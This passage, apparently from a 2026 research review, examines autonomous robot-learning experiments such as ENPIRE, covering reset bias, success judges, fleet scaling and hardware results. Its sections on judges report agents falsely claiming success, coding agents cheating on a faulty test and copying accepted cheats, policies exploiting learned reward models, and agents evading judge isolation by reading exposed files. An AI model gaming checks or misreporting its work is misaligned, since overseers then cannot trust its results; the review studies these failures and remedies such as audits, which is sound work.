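### How the reset can bias the results

The reset determines which situations the policy faces, so it can greatly change the measured success rate. For their cube task, Sharma and colleagues deliberately recorded all the demonstrations from a narrow range of starting positions. A policy trained only on these demonstrations picked up the cube 85% of the time from familiar positions and 8% of the time from others. A reset that always returned the cube to the familiar area would have given a success rate of 85% and hidden nearly all the failures. After autonomous practice from varied positions, the success rate was 100% from familiar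 positions and 82% from others.

Automatic resets tend to favor easy starting positions, because the positions a robot can restore most reliably are often the easiest to start from. For example, a robot can most reliably place a mug upright, in view and near the middle of the table. The policy then gets little training on mugs lying on their sides near the edge, and the experiment doesn't measure how well it handles them.

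People don't necessarily choose fairer starting positions than an automatic reset does. Jiang and colleagues point out that operators place objects according to their own judgment, so another laboratory can't reproduce the same mix. HALTER's starting condition is at least explicit. For example, the lemon is on the plate and the plate is on the table, though their exact positions can vary. Zhou and colleagues plotted where their reset left a toy eggplant in three runs of 50 trials and found similar positions in each run. This consistency makes comparisons between policies fairer, but the same hard cases can still be missing from every run.

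Failed resets can also inflate the score directly. If the eggplant is still in the sink when the next trial begins, a policy meant to put it there can score a success without touching it. Zhou and colleagues found three such cases in 50 trials, which could raise the success rate by up to six percentage points. A person can catch these cases by looking through the recordings, which takes one or two minutes for 50 trials.

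AutoEval also repeats any trial in which a motor fails and reports only the trials without motor failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the failures to harsh contact with the scene, so excluding those trials may make a policy that often hits things look better. Excluding a trial seems reasonable if the motor is at fault.

ENPIRE's resets introduce a different bias, which Xiao and colleagues chose deliberately. Each reset leaves the robot at the start of the hardest phase, with the pin already above the hole, the graphics card ready to insert or the gripper about to grasp the scissors. The success rates therefore measure only that phase. A robot that picked up and positioned a pin 90% of the time and then inserted it 99% of the time would complete the whole job only 89% of the time. In the experiment, a failed pickup happens during the reset, which can try again without affecting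 the policy's score.

The reset may also deliver the pin at a better angle than an ordinary pickup would. Xiao and colleagues partly counter this by having the reset vary the starting positions. For graphics-card insertion, they report a much wider range of positions than in their earlier work.

Starting at the hard part lets the robot spend its limited time on what it can't yet do. The best estimate of how much this helps comes from simulation. In *Embodied First Exam*, unlimited resets and saved states raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 28% to 53%, while knowing the exact position of every object raised it only to 45%.

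Resets also helped with steps that require precision, which are ENPIRE's focus, while exact object positions alone made little difference. GPT-6 Astra had failed 91 tasks at such a step. A second run under nearly the same conditions solved 19% of them, a run with exact object positions solved 21%, and a run with resets solved 36%. The gain on hardware could be much smaller, because these simulated resets could restore any saved moment of a task, while ENPIRE's resets return only to starting points that someone has prepared.

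### States that no reset can restore

Whether a state is beyond recovery often depends on what the robot can do. In 28 of FIND's 30 interventions, the objects were still within reach, but the robot couldn't handle the way they had landed. More demonstrations might have prevented many of these interventions. Eysenbach and colleagues' system can't distinguish an irreversible state from one its reset policy hasn't yet learned to handle. It treats repeated failure as a sign that it needs help.

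If an object falls on the floor, software can do little to help a robot bolted to a table, so the practical answer is to stop objects from falling. Zhou and colleagues tape things down and keep the arm inside a fixed workspace. They also train some of their image models to label a scene "invalid" when an object is out of reach, so the system can call someone instead of trying to reset the scene again.

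Some tasks use up their materials even when everything goes well. In ENPIRE's zip-tie task, a long tail might allow several cuts, but eventually a person or a machine has to provide a new tie. The number of trials that can run unattended therefore depends on the supply of ties.

Other changes are easy to miss because the scene looks the same. After about eight hours of continuous testing in AutoEval, one policy's success rate began to fall, even though the drawer was back in place each time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to overheated motors, and they now pause for 20 minutes every six hours to let the motors cool. Wear is permanent, but it seems to have mattered little here. After two months and about 200 hours of operation, the drawer had only light scratches and the test results had barely changed.

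Breakage is the most serious case, and learned resets offer limited protection against it. Eysenbach and colleagues' reset policy can stop the robot before it enters a state from which it probably can't return, but the policy can recognize the danger only after experiencing that state or a similar one. Their method also treats a broken wine glass as no worse than a block pushed out of reach, since both need one manual reset. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, but did not test this. Mistakes in their simulations did no physical damage, but a mistake on ENPIRE's workbench could destroy a graphics card.

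## How does the system know whether a trial succeeded?

Everything ENPIRE's agent does after a trial depends on the success judge's verdict. A failed trial that the judge counts as a success is a *false acceptance*. It raises the measured success rate, causes reinforcement learning to reward the movement that failed, and may lead the agent to keep the code change it was testing. The opposite error, a false rejection, wastes robot time and good data, but it doesn't make a bad policy look successful.

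### How ENPIRE's agent writes a judge

People record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and set targets for the judge's precision, recall and speed. Precision is the share of accepted trials that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. The agent then writes a program to serve as the judge and keeps revising it to meet the targets, much as it later revises the policy.

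For the zip tie, the judge has to detect whether the strap has passed through the head. The agent tried different text prompts for the image model SAM 3, cropped the images and adjusted depth thresholds to remove the background. In a single camera view, a strap that merely lies across the head can look as if it goes through, so the finished program checks the geometry in both a view from above and a view from the right.

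Xiao and colleagues also required each success check to return a result within 150 milliseconds, because the robot needs it while the trial is still running. The policy chooses four or five new target positions in that time. The agent met the limit by converting the image model to a faster format and processing several objects in one pass.

The pin judge relies less on the cameras. It uses an image to check that the pin's tip lines up with the hole, joint readings to work out how deep the pin has gone, and motor torque to estimate the contact force. This makes sense because a camera may not show whether the pin is fully inserted or has stopped a few millimeters short.

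The agent tests its zip-tie judge on labeled images that it is not allowed to use for training, and it cannot change how the test computes the score. Without these rules, it could write a program that recognizes those particular images. The agent is still allowed to study the judge's mistakes and try again, so the final score is probably somewhat higher than the judge would get on new images.

Xiao and colleagues give no error rates for the finished judges. The recordings contain only failures that people staged or happened to capture, and the policy will later fail in other ways. ENPIRE's definition of success adds to the risk of accepting a failed trial, because it lets a policy retry up to eight times within a trial. If a judge checks each attempt separately and wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, with independent errors, it will accept about 15% of trials that contain eight failed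 attempts.

### What each kind of judge gets wrong

A sensor rule, such as "the gripper is below this height", is quick, and a programmer can read and repair it. But it tests only what its author thought to measure. *PROVE* (2026) provides some evidence for this from simulation. It compares a benchmark's built-in success rules with a new automated judge for robots that move around and handle objects. The two disagreed on 8,677 simulated trials, and annotators who saw neither verdict sided with the new judge in 95.4% of them. The rules had perfect information about the scene, including the exact position of every object, so most of their errors must have come from a poor definition of success.

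A vision-language model can judge from the instruction and a recording whether the robot succeeded, and it can do this for almost any task without new code. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them with real robots. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model identifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and none of the 13 scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

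The judges were fairly reliable when they only had to see which object had moved. They did badly when the outcome depended on touch, such as whether a peg was fully in place, because the visible evidence may occupy only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's reasoning most closely and found that it tended to judge the trial a success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Longer reasoning didn't seem to solve the problem, since the model's reasoning was longer on average when it was wrong.

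All five models that developers had trained to detect robot failures scored below the general models they started from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, labeled almost every trial a failure. On a balanced set of 60 trials, it labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its published accuracy was 80.6%, but about 80% of the trials in its original test were failures. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what share of the test trials were failures.

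Another design measures the scene first and leaves only the reasoning to a language model. In HALTER, a language model uses a record of object positions both to plan resets and to judge how much of the task the robot completed. Jiang and colleagues report that its judgment matched a human annotator's in 90 of 100 trials on a real arm. Agreement ranged from 80% for cooking a carrot in a stock pot to 100% for putting a lemon in a drawer. In their version of AutoEval, the same language model matched the annotator in 76 trials.

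The original AutoEval uses a classifier trained for each task. Zhou and colleagues report that AutoEval's results closely match evaluations run by people. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that this comparison tests the whole system, not the classifier alone. If the classifier wrongly accepts five trials and wrongly rejects five others, the overall success rate is still correct, but an agent that learns from the individual trials learns from ten wrong results.

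Learned reward models are neural networks that give each recording a graded score, which is convenient for training because it can reward a policy's partial progress before the policy first succeeds. They have not been especially good at judging the final outcome. RoboReward-8B, one such model, scored 0.62 on FailBench.

Human judgment remains the reference for all of these. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, notes that people can judge any task and that their verdicts come closest to what the task intended, but are expensive. People also disagree with each other. When a second annotator relabeled 1,000 of the simulated trials in *PROVE*, the two sets of labels matched in 95.4% of cases. Testing against one person's labels therefore reveals little about differences between judges that are already about 95% accurate.

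An agent's own report of what it did may be much less reliable than any of these judges. *RAPID* (Allen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes a gantry-mounted robot arm for taking apart electric-car batteries, which language models operated through software commands. When the agent had to discover the available commands for itself, 13 of 30 trials failed, and the agent reported success in 11 of those 13. If it also reported success in the 17 trials that worked, 11 of its 28 success reports were false. With a hand-defined set of tools, no trials failed. This doesn't show that the agent had become a better judge of its own work, because there were no failures for it to misreport.

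### How many accepted trials are really failures?

Suppose a policy truly succeeds in a share $p$ of its trials. The judge accepts a share $t$ of the successes (the true-positive rate) and a share $f$ of the failures (the false-positive rate). Out of all trials, $pt$ are successes that the judge accepts, and $(1-p)f$ are failures that it accepts. The share of accepted trials that are really failures is therefore

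$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

This share depends heavily on how good the policy is. The table uses a judge that accepts 95% of successes, first with a false-positive rate of 20% and then 2%.

| True success rate | Measured success rate ($f = 0.2$) | Accepted trials that are failures ($f = 0.2$) | Accepted trials that are failures ($f = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 58% | 17% | 2% |
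| 20% | 35% | 46% | 8% |
| 5% | 24% | 80% | 29% |

A judge with a 20% false-positive rate accepts one in five failed trials. This does little harm when the policy succeeds 90% of the time, because few trials fail. When the policy succeeds 20% of the time, nearly half of the accepted trials are failures. An autonomous experiment usually starts with a weak policy, so false acceptances are most common early on, when the agent is choosing a direction and collecting its first "successful" trials to learn from.

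A vision-language judge could plausibly have a false-positive rate of 20% or more. If a judge made both kinds of error equally often, its false-positive rate would be 23% at a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and 40% at 0.60. For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, 73% of the trials accepted by the less accurate judge would be failures, compared with 80% if trials were accepted at random.

If the error rates stay constant, an experimenter can correct the measured success rate $m$ by rearranging the same quantities:

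$$p = \frac{m - f}{t - f}.$$

For the first judge in the table, a measured rate of 35% gives $(0.35 - 0.20)/(0.95 - 0.20) = 0.20$, the true rate. A very high measured rate can be close to the true rate even if the judge accepts some failures. If a judge accepts every success and 20% of failures, a measured rate of 99% means a true rate of 98.75%, ignoring chance variation from the limited number of trials.

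That reassurance depends on the false-positive rate staying at 20%. The experimenter measured that rate on a particular mix of failures, and training changes the mix the robot produces.

### Why training against a judge makes its errors worse

In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues simulated a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. After they trained the robot's policy with scores from Robometer, a learned reward model, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of trials in which it failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points. When they trained the same policy with the simulator's exact record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and these failures rose by only 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error.

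The usual check of a reward model, comparing its scores for randomly chosen successes and failures, would not have revealed the problem. The success scored higher 85% of the time, but about five in six of the initial policy's failures were trials in which the robot achieved little, and those were easy to score low. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time. Rising success during training would also have looked like a good sign.

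Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about training that limits how far a policy may move from its starting point. The ideal outcome of such training is

$$\pi^{*}(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability that the initial policy produces trial $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is the judge's score, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. Each kind of trial becomes more or less common according to how its score compares with the scores of the trials it can replace. A failure doesn't have to outscore a success to become more common.

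In a made-up example, the initial policy succeeds in 17% of trials, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and achieves nothing in 69%, and the judge scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives 34% successes, 25% wrong drawers and 41% trials that achieve nothing. Wrong-drawer failures become much more common even though the judge ranks the three outcomes in the right order, because they replace lower-scoring trials.

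The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each training method. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, and the policy trained against Robometer did so in 24.2%. If a judge accepted all wrong-drawer failures and rejected every other kind, its false-positive rate would rise from 9% to 29% without any change to the judge. The correction formula would give the wrong answer because it would still use the old rate.

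A search for high scores selects whatever scores highly, including behavior that the judge overrates by mistake, so this can happen without an agent that wants to cheat. A coding agent adds another layer of search because it tries many changes to the training code and keeps those that score best.

An inaccurate judge can also lead to bad decisions. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents practice in simulation without an external judge, so each agent had to write its own. In one run, Claude Opus 5 tuned its judge of object placement on 16 trials. Only three were failures, and in all three nothing had moved, so the judge had no examples of an object that moved to the wrong place. It later classified 699 trials as successes, 91% of them incorrectly.

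The agent used the same judge to decide when to stop trying, so 637 trials ended without another attempt to grasp the object. The agent then recorded the judge's reliability as an established fact, and every later session started from that assumption. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without this judge reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Three runs are too few to measure precisely how much the judge lowered the success rate, especially as Wang and colleagues found that repeated runs often differ widely. But the judge probably explains much of the gap, because 637 trials stopped too early.

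### Could a bad result spread through a fleet?

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether coding agents pick up cheating from each other. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automated tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. The study covered 17 experiments and 20,111 agents.

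When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could read the code of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. ENPIRE used both models.

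All of these tasks were programming problems, so applying the result to robot fleets is an inference. It is worth taking seriously because ENPIRE's agents adopt each other's changes mainly by success rate. A policy that exploits the judge would appear in the shared repository with a high score, similar to Vaid's "accepted" label.

Agents in ENPIRE should be less tempted to exploit the judge, because an honest policy can satisfy it, while no honest program could pass Vaid's faulty test. They may also exploit it without realizing. An agent could copy a change because the measured success rate rose, when the change only made the judge accept more failed trials. Testing the change at another station would not reveal the flaw, because all eight stations use the same judge.

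Written notes seem to pass on false beliefs more readily than the habit of cheating. When Vaid gave fresh agents a new problem and only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if it had not. In *SEAR*, however, the Opus run's notes carried its trust in a broken judge into every later session. ENPIRE's written summary of the pin experiments could pass on a similar mistake.

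### Which remedies work?

Freezing the judge, as in ENPIRE, doesn't stop a policy from exploiting errors the judge already makes. The reward models in *CriticHack* were frozen throughout training, and wrong-drawer failures still increased.

Hiding the judge from the agent gives some further protection. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should report both how often the judge is wrong and whether an agent can inspect or query it. In *SEAR*'s main simulated tests, the judge runs in a separate container with its own starting scenes. It receives only the finished policy and ignores any report of success from the policy. Agents still got around this separation, for example by reading object shapes from files the designers had left accessible.

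Hiding the judge's code from the agent also doesn't stop a policy from learning to exploit the judge, because training needs only the scores. It is better to have a second judge, or a person, whose verdicts never reach the agent during training. In ENPIRE, the same judge rewards the policy and produces the success rate that the agents try to raise. In *SEAR*'s tests on a real robot, a separate evaluator compared images from before and after each final trial, and the operator confirmed its verdict.

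Adding more judges of the same kind helps only a little. A majority vote of the three best models on FailBench scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone, at roughly three times the cost. Cropping the recording to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 percentage points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A different kind of evidence may help more. Four of the FailBench sources include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues tested only images, so their results don't show how much touch would improve the verdicts. ENPIRE's use of depth and torque for the pin seems sensible, given how badly the image-based judges did on contact.

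Luo and colleagues offer a check that an experimenter can run before any training. The experimenter scores a batch of trials from the initial policy, sorts the failures by type and looks for a type that scores higher than the trials it could replace. The check's prediction held in all nine studies where they tried it. For the drawer task, they also found a fix, which was to render each recording again with the objects that the instruction didn't mention back in their original places, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no credit. After training with these scores, the real arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2% before the fix. This method is easiest to use in a simulator, where scenes are easy to redraw, and someone still has to think of the kind of mistake it is meant to prevent.

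Independent audits of accepted trials can catch mistakes that nobody predicted. A person reviews a random sample of the trials the judge accepted and counts the failures, which directly estimates the share in the formula. With the 20% false-positive rate used above, 50 accepted trials from a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would contain about 23 failures, so even a small audit would expose the problem. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the same number would contain about one failure, so the auditor would need a larger sample.

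Auditing takes little time, judging by the minute or two that 50 AutoEval recordings took. The audits should continue during training, because the policy's failures change as it learns. The auditor should give a verdict before seeing the judge's. Video alone may not show whether a pin has stopped just short of the bottom of the hole, but a gentle tug or a depth gauge could. An auditor would still pass a trial that succeeded in a dangerous way, unless they also looked for that.

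Reviewing only the trials on which two judges disagree, as the annotators did for *PROVE*, saves more time, but the reviewer never sees the trials that both judges got wrong in the same way.

Catching a false acceptance may not be enough if other agents have already seen it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated. Explicit warnings worked better. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 teammates also cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and 2 did after a second warning. If robot fleets behave similarly, an auditor who finds a false acceptance should correct the score, remove the code and data from the shared repository, and tell the other agents what was wrong.

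## What have agents achieved on real robots so far?

Xiao and colleagues report that ENPIRE's coding agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on real robot arms in tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. A trial counts as a success if the policy completes the task within eight tries. Other groups have since published hardware results, mostly from a few dozen trials and with a person doing more of the work.

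### What ENPIRE's agents did

Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents on Push-T and pin insertion: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running Kimi K2.6.

For Push-T, the agents wrote the policy as ordinary code instead of training a neural network. All three solved the task in simulation, but two then failed on the real arm. These failures were hard to predict from the simulation results, where the agents differed mainly in speed, with Kimi Code taking about twice as long as the other two.

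Xiao and colleagues then encouraged the agents to combine code with trained networks. On pin insertion, where the goal was 50 successes in a row, ENPIRE reached a 100% success rate sooner than an earlier method that kept a person in the loop. Some of the same researchers had developed that method, and ENPIRE's agents started from its training code. The agents therefore improved on a method that already worked well, as most human researchers do.

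The evidence for the other tasks is more limited. Agents that received the written lessons from pin insertion reached what Xiao and colleagues call a high success rate on graphics-card insertion, but this doesn't show how much the lessons contributed. In a comparison of similar systems, Wang and colleagues describe ENPIRE's evidence of generalization as qualitative. For the zip tie, the agent used a technique it had found in simulation, where a VLA grasped objects more reliably if a program first moved the gripper to just above them. The real robot picked up the scissors in the same way.

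Xiao and colleagues tested the value of images on a simplified Push-T task, in which the robot has to turn the block by about 180° and leave it within 10° of the target angle. According to their project page, Codex first succeeded after 55 minutes with direct access to images, 72 minutes with none, and 99 minutes with descriptions from another model.

### How much do eight tries help?

If every try has the same chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

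$$1 - (1 - p)^8.$$

This equals 0.99 when $p = 1 - 0.01^{1/8} \approx 0.44$. A policy that fails 56% of its tries would therefore score 99%, and one that succeeds on a quarter of them would score 90%. This assumes eight tries in total, the usual meaning of "pass@8", the label on the project page. If the policy gets a first try and then eight more, a 40% chance per try is enough to score 99%.

Real tries are not independent, so the first-try success rate could be higher or lower than 44%. A policy that fails from a hard starting position will probably fail from it again. If a policy always succeeded on the first try from 99% of positions and never succeeded from the rest, its first-try success rate would also be 99%. A policy that uses information from a failed try to improve the next one could reach 99% with a first-try rate below 44%.

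Xiao and colleagues deliberately count recoveries as successes. The policy sees each failure before it retries, so the measure covers both precision and the ability to correct a mistake. They argue that reliable real-world use requires both. The argument is reasonable for pin insertion, since a robot that misses the hole and then corrects itself has still done the job. It is weaker for cutting, because a robot can't undo a cut in the wrong place, and for work with a strict time limit. A first-try success rate for each task would show how much of the 99% comes from recovery.

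### How much faster are eight robots than one?

Xiao and colleagues ran Push-T and pin insertion with fleets of one, four and eight robots, each robot with its own agent. The table shows roughly how long each fleet took to reach a top score on Push-T and near-perfect success on pin insertion. The last two columns give each time multiplied by the number of robots.

| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Robot time, one robot | Robot time, eight robots |
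|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 5 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | 40 minutes | Over 1.5 hours | 5.3 hours |

Eight robots finished in less than half the time, but occupied about three times as much robot time in total.

Some of the work can't be divided among robots. Suppose that the total time is $T(N) = s + w/N$, where $N$ is the number of robots, $w$ is the time one robot would need for the work that can be divided, and $s$ is the time needed for the rest. The Push-T figures then give $w \approx 3.4$ hours and $s \approx 1.6$ hours, so even an unlimited fleet would need more than an hour and a half. This rough estimate uses only two data points and is probably optimistic, because it leaves out the time spent on coordination, which grows with the number of robots.

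In ENPIRE, robot utilization fell as the fleet grew, and the total number of tokens needed to reach a successful policy grew much faster than the time fell. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a larger fleet trades token efficiency for speed. One robot needed less than a working day for either task, so a laboratory that can wait until the next morning may do better with just one.

### Results from other laboratories

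FIND, which chooses its next task to suit the scene, and *SimEX*, which runs most of its experiments in simulation, both produced results on real arms. So did two systems that earlier sections have not covered. *From Digital to Physical* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboCoach, an agent that writes and revises the code for training robot policies. In *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent developed policies for a motorized endoscope, a flexible medical camera.

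| System | Tasks on hardware | Comparison | Result | Trials behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | Eight tabletop tasks | 55% before practice | 71.9% | 800 |
| *SimEX* | Plates, a towel and barcodes | 3 of 30 for the best alternative | 26 of 30 | 30 |
| EndoRSI | Inserting an endoscope into an opening | 2 of 21 for the first policy | 17 of 21 | 21 |
| RoboCoach | Four tasks in two laboratories | 51% for reference policies | 68% | 10 or 18 per task |

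FIND's gain of 17 percentage points is among the smallest in the table, but it has the strongest evidence. Fang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment five times, and people judged 20 trials of each task at the end of each run. The vision-language model that the system uses to assess success gave a final success rate of 70.4%, close to the rate based on human judgments.

FIND also shows why its results are hard to compare with ENPIRE's. A policy that succeeds on 55% of single tries would succeed at least once in eight independent tries 99.8% of the time. By that measure, FIND's robot would have scored close to 100% before it practiced.

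*SimEX* put four plates into a container in all ten trials. It folded a towel in eight of ten trials, and scanned and stored two objects in eight of ten. A plate lying flat can't be picked up from directly above, so the agent had to find another way to grasp it. The final policy chose which side of the plate to grasp based on its distance from the container. For the scanning task, the agent found a way to use only one arm, which avoided coordinating two.

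Lei and colleagues developed most of RoboCoach's policies in simulation and then trained them further for the real robots. One laboratory used a mix of simulated and real data for this further training, and the other used only real data. The comparison policies came from training code that experts had published with standard robot benchmarks. That code is a respectable baseline, but an expert who spent the same effort adapting it to these four tasks might have done better. Li and colleagues report 10 or 18 trials per task, so the difference between 51% and 68% is roughly ten extra successes.

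A coding agent can also redesign the robot itself. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), four agents designed small robots to cross obstacles, and people built 135 of them by hand. When the simulator used publicly available data about the parts, none of the first 15 designs that worked in simulation crossed the real course. An agent then improved the simulator using measurements it had requested and videos of real runs. Across all difficulty levels, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality. Having an agent watch a video of its robot failing and then redesign it removed 72% of the failures on the two easier levels. The robots did not learn between trials, but the result supports a basic assumption of autonomous experiments, that agents can learn from watching a physical failure.

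### An endoscope policy that improved over four generations

In the endoscopy study, the policy had to steer the endoscope's tip toward an opening in an artificial model and then through it. Ng and colleagues had recordings of two related skills, tracking a target and moving along an artificial colon, but none of the insertion itself.

The researchers first proposed lining up the endoscope and then pushing it forward. The agent checked this against the recordings and wrote a rule that advanced the endoscope once the policy had predicted very little bending four times in a row. The rule looked sensible on recorded data but failed in all 16 attempts on the robot, and a person had to press the emergency stop each time. The endoscope typically lunged forward within 0.15 seconds, and the policy had not learned to stop on contact.

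Prediction error on the recordings was generally a poor guide to how well a policy would control a robot. A program that ignored the camera and copied the previous correct movement had a lower error than the agent's policies, because the movements changed so little from one moment to the next. The program could not have controlled a robot by itself, since it had to be given the correct movement at every step.

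The researchers then prioritized a single neural network that could learn to stop, and the agent built one. The first generation succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts. The agent trained the second generation to imitate those two successes, with new instructions and movement settings, and it succeeded in 8. For the third, the agent also used moments shortly before a failed attempt ended and moments when the endoscope was advancing while sharply bent, training the policy to keep steering at those points but stop moving forward. The third generation succeeded in 14 attempts and the fourth in 17. Emergency stops fell from five in the first generation to none in the later ones.

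A separate series of policies that learned only from its own successes reached 3 of 21. This suggests that learning from failures helped, but the two series also differed in their instructions and movement settings. To estimate the effect of the settings, Ng and colleagues gave the success-only policy the fourth generation's settings, and its score in a test on pig tissue rose from 4 of 21 to 7. The fourth-generation policy scored 16 of 21 in that test, so the settings explain only part of the difference.

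The final policy also worked fairly well in conditions it had not trained on. It succeeded in 13 to 15 of 21 attempts when the light was dimmer, the model was changed or a different endoscope was used. But people steering the endoscope by remote control succeeded in all 21 attempts on pig tissue, and novices did as well as experienced operators.

The agent had much more human help than ENPIRE's agents did in their second stage. People authorized every policy before it ran, labeled the outcomes, and could stop the endoscope at any time. The agent analyzed the results, wrote the code and prepared the training data. This division of labor seems sensible for a medical robot. The study is good evidence that a coding agent can learn from physical failures when it has reliable labels, but it provides less evidence about whether the agent could work unattended.

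### How quickly can a model get a robot working?

Anthropic's Project Fetch tested whether Claude could get an unfamiliar robot dog working. In the second phase, from June 2026, Ilie and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 a laptop connected to the robot. The model had to connect to the camera and laser sensor, write a program for steering the robot, track the robot's path and detect a beach ball.

On the four tasks that both earlier human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three runs. The team with access to an older Claude model had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. The teams consisted of eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts. Opus 4.7 also needed about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude. A researcher approved its commands and its move to each new task.

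The model still could not fetch the ball. It positioned the robot behind the ball but did not control the pushes well enough to bring it back. The human teams' programs had failed at the same point, although people could fetch the ball when they steered the robot by hand. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a working program. Fetching requires the program to see where the ball has rolled and adjust the next push, much as Push-T does with a block. Ilie and colleagues expect that Claude could fetch the ball with more time and supporting software.

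### Have newer models done better?

ENPIRE's experiments used models that are now several generations old. The best evidence on whether newer models would improve the loop comes from simulation. On *SimEX*'s simulated barcode tasks, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 67% to 82%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached 85%.

In most hardware tests of newer models, the model has either steered the robot live or written a program for one task, and results vary widely. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes 33 trials in which GPT-6 Astra controlled real arms on 12 tasks. The model fully succeeded once, at stacking bowls, and the researchers halted the tests for safety. They treat the trials as diagnostic rather than as a benchmark result. Yet *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) cites another evaluation, using the same make of arm as ENPIRE, in which GPT-6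 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 succeeded every time on a small assembly task.

Success seems to depend largely on the task and on what the model has to work out for itself. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model wrote code for a robot hand to pick up a soft toy. The code failed, even after the model had summarized its mistakes and received a hint from a person. When the model followed human-written grasping scripts, the robot picked up the toy in every trial.

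*HexaShell* (2026) reports a better result for model-written code. GPT-6.1 Terra programmed a two-armed robot to remember the colors of three blocks, cover them with cups and uncover them again, and the robot succeeded in all 10 trials. GPT-6 Astra judged those trials, so the count depends on how accurately it did so. None of these tests shows whether a newer model would improve a policy faster over hours of physical trials.

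### Has anyone repeated ENPIRE's experiments?

No independent laboratory appears to have repeated ENPIRE's experiments at close to full length, although Xiao and colleagues have released the code. Hu and colleagues came closest when they built a version of ENPIRE's loop to compare with *SimEX*. On real arms of the same type, their version of the loop succeeded in 2 of 10 trials with plates, 1 of 10 with the towel and none with the barcodes.

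This doesn't refute the original result, because the tasks were different and practice was limited to five trials per task. A stronger model didn't make up for having so few trials. In the simulated barcode tests, the same version of ENPIRE succeeded 9% of the time with Opus 5 and never with the other three models. The comparison is also not fully independent, because Guanya Shi was a senior author of both *SimEX* and ENPIRE.

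The lack of a replication is not surprising, since less than six months have passed and a full one would need eight two-armed stations. Researchers have also been busy building new systems. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a general-purpose agent operated the robot in roughly 1% of new robotics papers at the start of 2026 and in 4.5% by October. A smaller replication, with one station and the pin task, would be one of the more useful experiments in this area, and it would take a few hours of robot time once someone had built the reset and the judge.

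### Are these robots improving themselves?

ENPIRE's title describes its results as "self-improvement", and the name EndoRSI stands for "Endoscopic Recursive Self-Improvement". Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Who Improves the Robot?*, concluding that none of the work they surveyed demonstrates recursive self-improvement in a physical robot.

What a robot uses to perform a task, such as its policy, is distinct from the procedure that improves it, such as the training code and the rule for keeping changes. A system improves itself if it uses physical experience to make and keep changes that raise its performance, without a person writing those changes. Self-improvement is recursive only if the system also changes its improvement procedure and the new procedure produces better improvements than the old one.

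To test this, an experimenter would give the old and new procedures the same starting policy, data and budget, and see which produces the better robot across several tasks. An evaluator that the system cannot read, train on or change must score the results. Zhou, Yang and colleagues define six levels, from L0, where the system keeps no changes of its own, to L5, which requires this kind of independent evidence.

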